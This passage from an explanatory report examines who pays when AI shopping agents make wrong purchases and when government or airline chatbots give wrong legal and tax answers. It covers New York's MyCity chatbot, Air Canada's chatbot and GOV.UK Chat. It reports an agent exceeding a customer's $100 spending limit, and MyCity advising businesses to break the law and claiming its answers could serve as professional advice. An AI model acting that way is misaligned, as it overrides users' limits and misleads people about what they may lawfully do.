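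Merchants object that they may lose money even though they did nothing wrong. The shop sold a $400 coat at the advertised price to an agent with a valid card. If the customer wins the dispute, the shop loses the money through a chargeback, and a shop with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its card processing. Goodwin warns that some customers who just dislike the agent's choice will claim they never accepted the goods. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent's company, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises companies to check whether their contracts let them see the agent's logs, which they would need to contest such a claim.

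American officials have stated principles but no rule. Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability, authentication and fraud as the main obstacles to trust in agents that buy on their own in his September 2026 Miami speech, *Payments in the Age of AI Agents*. He asked who is liable for an incorrect purchase, according to The Tribune's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) reports his view that a payment system will have to check whether an agent is authorized to pay for the buyer, as well as whether the buyer may pay. Existing fraud checks may also need adjusting because they look for human spending patterns. In November, Waller said that finance was still far from being able to rely on agents for transactions, according to Reuters' *le système financier est encore loin de l'IA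 autonome*.

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suggested on 25 September that developers who instruct AI agents would be liable for harm, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He objects to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. He was speaking generally, after incidents in which agents had entered other organisations' systems. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that he also said businesses using agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also told Congress in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build. But when a senator asked a Treasury nominee in November who should pay for a transfer made by a rogue agent, she took no position.

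Ferguson argues that people give tools instructions and remain responsible for the results. In the $400 example, the customer told the agent to stop at $100, so the argument suggests that the company whose agent exceeded that limit is responsible. That company can also prevent the error most easily, by enforcing the limit in ordinary code. It would be reasonable to make the company pay whenever its agent exceeds a recorded limit, and to make the bank pay if it received the limit and failed to apply it. The customer should normally bear the cost of a poor choice within the limit, because otherwise shops would be paying for changes of mind. The bank could refund the customer first and recover the money afterwards, as in Europe's rules for companies that start bank transfers.

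### Voluntary protection

The major card networks go further than American law by promising that cardholders won't have to pay for unauthorised transactions. This spares customers the $50 they might otherwise lose to a thief. It doesn't necessarily help when an agent makes a mistaken purchase, because the network may regard the purchase as authorised.

American Express's promise to cover erroneous purchases by agents is aimed at this gap, but it applies only to agents registered with the company. If the customer bought the $400 coat with an American Express card through a registered agent, a recorded limit of $100 would make the error easy to show. It would be harder if the customer had asked for "a reasonably priced coat", since someone would have to decide whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed their mind. Before relying on such a promise, customers should check which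 cards and countries it covers, what counts as an error and how soon they have to claim.

Customers could also lose protection if agents pay outside the card networks. Some crypto and AI companies are building ways to do this, partly to avoid the fees merchants pay on card purchases, which help fund chargebacks and the promises to cardholders. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for the lowest price might choose one of these cheaper methods, and the customer might learn only after an error that it has fewer protections. Customers should therefore be able to specify how an agent pays as well as how much it spends.

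### What to do on finding the error

The customer should act in this order:

1. **Stop further payments.** Cancel the agent's permission in its app, and tell the bank that its payments are no longer authorised. Under Regulation E, the customer can remain liable for the agent's later payments until the bank knows. If a criminal may be involved, block the card as well.
2. **Report the error in the same call.** Give the date and amount and explain what is wrong. Be accurate about any permission the agent had, because a false claim could itself be fraud. Ask the bank to try to recall the money.
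3. **Save the evidence.** Keep the original request, the spending limit, the confirmation screen and the receipt before the app deletes them.
4. **Confirm the report in writing.** Do this within 10 business days, even if the bank hasn't asked, and keep a copy.
5. **Refuse or return unwanted goods.** Using the coat makes it harder to argue that the purchase brought no benefit.
6. **Claim from the others involved.** Ask the agent's company for its records and a refund, and use any protection that comes with the card.
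7. **Challenge a refusal.** Ask for the documents the bank relied on, then complain to the CFPB in the United States or the Financial Ombudsman Service in Britain.

The bank has its own sequence:

1. **Limit the loss.** Block further payments from the same source and contact the receiving bank while the money may still be there.
2. **Record when the report arrived.** The deadlines run from that moment, even if the customer reported the error by telephone.
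3. **Preserve the records.** Save the conversation, the draft, the screen the customer approved, the action log and any mandate.
4. **Establish who caused the payment.** If it was the bank's own assistant, refund the customer at once and look for others with the same error.
5. **Give provisional credit on time.** If the cause is still unclear after 10 business days, the customer shouldn't have to wait for the bank, the shop and the agent's company to agree.
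6. **Decide and explain.** Correct the error within one business day of finding it. If the bank refuses the claim, it should tell the customer which other company may owe them the money and what evidence to ask for.

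## Correcting wrong answers from government assistants

A wrong answer from a government assistant can lead someone to miss a tax deadline or leave a benefit unclaimed. Unlike a bank's overpayment, such an error often leaves no payment to reverse. The answer usually has no legal force, because a statute sets the tax or benefit and an official's error can't change the statute.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

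In October 2023, New York City announced an assistant for business owners, built on Microsoft's AI service, as part of its MyCity website. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages.

Reporters tested New York City's chatbot the following spring. It wrongly told them that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants because of their source of income, according to The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). Days later, Offenhartz's *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) reported that it had also said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

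Mayor Eric Adams kept the assistant online and said that letting users find problems was a normal way to improve new technology. The city's technology office said the assistant had already given thousands of people accurate answers, according to Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the assistant whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit which questions the assistant would accept. In March 2025, the city expanded the assistant's scope to city services in general.

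The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the assistant was still unreliable that December. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the assistant said it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

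The technology office replied that accuracy was above 95% and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors calculated that accuracy in August 2025 would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% if the office had counted every question asked. They also rejected its feedback measure. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively, and the office's method treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' own figure, 71% negative, covers only the few users who chose to rate an answer, so neither feedback percentage shows how often the assistant was wrong.

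Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the assistant "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had taken it down by 4 February and redirected its page to the city's main website. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone. A 2025 law requires the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would create a process for complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026 and has $1.4 million for six staff, but in July there was no sign that it existed.

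Removing the assistant stopped new wrong answers but didn't help anyone who had acted on the old ones. Neither The Markup's reports nor the audit mentions any attempt to find those people. The victims may also include people who never used the assistant, such as café staff whose employer kept their tips because of its answer.

The owner would probably have had no defence against repaying the money, because New York's courts seldom hold the city to an official's mistake. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit that officials had issued in error, and the developer eventually had to remove the top 12 floors of a finished tower.

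### Relying on official advice in the United States

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a federal disability pension. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime as a school bus driver, so he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The limit was 80% of the current pay for his old job. Until 1982, pensioners lost the pension only if they exceeded the limit two years in a row, but Congress changed this to a single year. The office told Richmond the old rule and gave him an official form that still stated it. He earned $19,936, which was over the limit, and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993.

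In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Richmond, who had relied on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has acted on it. The Court held that under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as a statute provides, and the statute denied him the pension. If wrong advice could bind the Treasury, officials who disliked a new restriction on benefits could defeat it by telling people that it didn't apply to them.

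Suing for damages wouldn't have worked either. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs by its employees, but not for false statements, whether careless or deliberate.

The Court left the remedy to Congress, which had just created one for Social Security. Under a 1989 law, if an officer or employee of the Social Security Administration misinforms someone about their eligibility and they don't apply as a result, the agency restores what they lost by treating them as having applied on the day it misinformed them, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. An assistant is neither an officer nor an employee, so someone it misled would have to argue that the law also covers the agency's software. Congress could settle the question with a short amendment.

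Tax law gives less protection to people who rely on a wrong answer. The Interactive Tax Assistant, a tool from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), asks set questions and then gives an answer. Cauble's *Disclaimers* discusses two examples of its use from *Automated Agencies*, a book by the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky. In one, the tool leads a graduate to believe that the cost of a business degree is deductible when it isn't. The graduate still owes the tax and may owe a penalty, though they can argue that they acted in good faith and with reasonable cause. In the other, the tool leads a student to report a swimming scholarship as income when she may not have had to. If she finds out too late to amend her return, her reliance on the tool doesn't give her more time.

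The IRS must cancel a penalty that results from its wrong written advice, but only if an officer or employee gave the advice in reply to a specific written request. The tool displays a notice that its answers don't qualify, which cites a section of the tax code but doesn't explain what this means for the user.

Many people expect more protection from wrong official guidance than they have. In October 2023, Cauble surveyed Americans about hypothetical taxpayers misled by official guidance. Between 48% and 56% thought that someone who had overpaid because of a software tool would get extra time to correct their return. The figures for printed guidance and the telephone helpline were similar, so people seem to expect protection when they rely on official guidance in general, not just software.

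### Relying on official advice in Britain

British courts can require a public body to honour a statement it has made, under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The statement must be clear and unqualified, and someone who relies on tax advice must have given the tax authority all the relevant facts. Even then, the court weighs fairness to that person against the public interest, and it generally won't order officials to do what a statute forbids.

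An answer from GOV.UK Chat would only weakly support such a claim. The government's guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), calls the tool experimental and tells users to double-check its answers. The tool also belongs to DSIT, while HMRC collects the tax. Richmond had a similar problem, because the board that first heard his case pointed out that the Navy, not the agency that paid his pension, had misinformed him. Few people who see an answer under the GOV.UK name would ask which department is responsible for it.

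The claim may also need a separate court case. In *HMRC v Noor* (2013), a businessman relied on the tax authority's helpline for advice about VAT. The Upper Tribunal held that the ordinary tax tribunal had no power to decide whether he had a legitimate expectation. Claims like his generally have to go to the High Court for judicial review, which is expensive and has a three-month time limit.

Under Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, the government can make claimants repay an overpayment even if its own error caused it. Under several older benefits, it could generally do so only if the claimant had misstated or failed to disclose something.

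Officials can choose not to recover an overpayment, and courts occasionally stop them from recovering one. In 2023 the High Court ruled for a woman who had received more than £8,000 too much in Universal Credit. She had questioned the payments, and officials had assured her they were correct. Answers from GOV.UK Chat would be harder to rely on in court because it can't see anyone's claim, whereas those officials were discussing hers.

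A missed claim can be harder to put right. Officials can backdate Universal Credit by one month at most, and only for listed reasons, which include a breakdown of the online claims system but not wrong official information. If an assistant wrongly told someone entitled to £100 a week that they didn't qualify, and they discovered the mistake 26 weeks later, they would have lost £2,600 and could only ask for discretionary compensation.

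### When a company's chatbot is wrong

Companies have much less protection. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

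In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded the customer C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. It was based on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone relies on. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes such claims, so an American who lost the same amount through a federal assistant's mistake couldn't bring the same case.

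The commissioner responsible for New York's business services alluded to the Air Canada case in March 2024, shortly before reporters published the MyCity errors. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup. He meant that a government must not lose people's trust. Legally, however, a government is less likely than an airline to have to compensate someone for a wrong answer.

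### Should governments have to stand behind the answers?

The main argument for making government departments pay for losses caused by their assistants' wrong answers is that the government controls the risk. It chooses the model, writes the guidance and decides how much to test, while the user sees only a confident answer on an official site. A loss that could ruin one household would be small when spread across all taxpayers. Paying for errors would also give departments a reason to look for them.

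Fairness between rich and poor also matters, because people who depend on free official guidance usually can't sue over bad advice the way people who can afford an accountant can. For this reason, Blank and Osofsky (2021), in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, consider revising the law on reliance, making warnings clearer, and studying how reliance varies with income and race.

Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose his case but thought the constitutional argument was a distraction, because Congress had already set aside money for the pensions. He doubted that the Court would apply its rule to a disabled serviceman who had permanently lost his whole pension by trusting an official promise.

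But forcing a government to treat a wrong answer as law could harm other people. If New York had honoured its assistant's answer about tips, café workers would have lost money they were legally owed. Such a rule would also reward people for repeating a question until they got the answer they wanted. Suppose an assistant wrongly says "no tax is due" in one reply out of 20. Someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting that answer at least once, and could save it and ignore the others.

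These problems largely disappear if the government pays compensation and leaves the law unchanged. The café owner would return the tips and claim any losses from the city. Someone who had seen 19 correct answers couldn't show that they had reasonably relied on the twentieth, wrong one.

The other objection is that governments would withdraw useful services. The Supreme Court predicted in Richmond's case that liability would lead officials to give less advice, which would hurt poor people most. But Congress's remedy for missed Social Security claims hasn't stopped the agency from advising people, and New York dropped its assistant even though it didn't have to compensate anyone.

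The cost of compensating users for wrong answers would depend on how often the assistant made harmful mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 cost the user £2,000, full compensation would average £2 per question, plus the cost of handling claims. A department could compare that with the cost of answering the question by telephone. Users already bear these losses, so compensation would mostly shift them to the department.

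### Remedies short of changing the law

Waiving penalties is the easiest step, because the user still pays the correct tax. In Richmond's case, Justice White distinguished between stopping the government from using a discretionary power and making it break a statute. Waiving a penalty is usually closer to the first.

Blank and Osofsky argue that people who relied on automated guidance to their detriment should be spared certain penalties, according to the tax blog Procedurally Taxing. They argue that a tool that asks for personal details and replies in personal language can convince people that its answer addresses their own case. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) similarly warns about relying too much on guidance that seems personal. Such overreliance is even more likely with an assistant that answers questions in the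 user's own words.

Interest on late tax is harder to waive because the user had the money in the meantime, but an agency that caused the delay can sometimes cover it. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, quotes instructions that let an agency pay interest an employee owes because of the agency's errors, if the agency has authority to spend money for that purpose.

For missed claims, governments could copy the Social Security rule and treat the date of the wrong answer as the date of the claim. The state would then pay only what it would have paid if the assistant had been right. The rule should cover late appeals too, since a person who believes they have no case is unlikely to appeal in time.

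Some losses need compensation in cash. British departments can already make discretionary payments for maladministration, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman can recommend more, but ministers don't have to agree. In December 2024 they refused to pay the compensation the ombudsman had recommended for women affected by poor communication about a rise in the state pension age. The US Congress sometimes passes a private law to help one person whom officials misled, but this would be too slow for an assistant that could mislead thousands. A published scheme would be more dependable. It could pay up to a fixed limit when a user gave the relevant facts, reasonably believed the answer and lost money by acting on it.

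All of these remedies depend on proof of what the assistant said. Moffatt had a screenshot, and LITRG advises GOV.UK Chat users to take one. The guidance recommends that users clear their chats before asking about something new, but they then lose access to their earlier questions and answers.

The assistant should offer users a dated copy of the question, the full answer and the links. A digital signature would show whether anyone had altered the copy, which a screenshot can't do. If users kept these copies, the government wouldn't have to store everyone's conversations for years.

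### One taxpayer's position

Suppose Nina owns a house as an investment, and it has gained £100,000 in value since she bought it. On 1 June 2026 she asks GOV.UK Chat whether she will owe capital gains tax if she gives it to her sister. It answers no, as it did in LITRG's test. She transfers the house on 1 July, not knowing that she has 60 days to report the gain and pay the tax. Her accountant tells her on 20 May 2027, and she files and pays ten days later.

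After the £3,000 annual allowance, tax on the gain at the higher rate of 24% comes to £23,280. This table assumes interest of 8% a year.

| What Nina owes | Amount | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | £23,280 | She has to pay, unless a court undoes the gift |
| Penalties for filing nine months late | £1,264 | HMRC or a tribunal may cancel them |
| Interest | About £1,400 | She probably has to pay, but can ask for compensation |

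Nina first needs to prove what the assistant told her. The app showed her conversation for 90 days, until 30 August 2026, the day the tax was due. The government keeps its own log for 12 months, so when she learns of the mistake she has 12 days left to ask DSIT for a copy. She should give the exact date and time and as much of the wording as she remembers, because DSIT can't easily find the conversation from her login. She also needs evidence that she relied on the answer, such as a message to her sister about it.

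She can ask HMRC to cancel the penalties on the grounds that she had a reasonable excuse, and appeal to the tax tribunal if it refuses. It helps if she filed quickly after learning of the mistake, because an excuse doesn't cover further delay. HMRC could reply that she was told to check GOV.UK Chat's answers. Her case is stronger if she can show that she asked a clear question and got an unqualified "no".

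She can complain to DSIT about the answer and ask it to cover the interest and her accountant's extra fees. If it refuses, her MP can refer the complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, normally within a year of her learning of the problem. She might get a modest payment, but she is unlikely to get the £23,280 from the government because, as LITRG points out, taxpayers remain responsible for following the tax rules.

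How much the wrong answer cost her depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have given the house away anyway, she would have owed the same tax, so the answer cost her only the penalties, interest and fees. If she would have kept the house, the answer led to a tax bill she could have avoided or postponed.

In that case, Nina's best chance of avoiding the tax may be to undo the gift. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that courts can set aside a gift made because of a sufficiently serious mistake, including one about tax. The law would then generally treat the gift as if it had never happened, so she would no longer owe the tax. A copy of the answer would help to show that she had a definite false belief and hadn't simply failed to think about tax. But she would have to pay for a court case she might lose, and if she won, her sister would have to give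 back the house.
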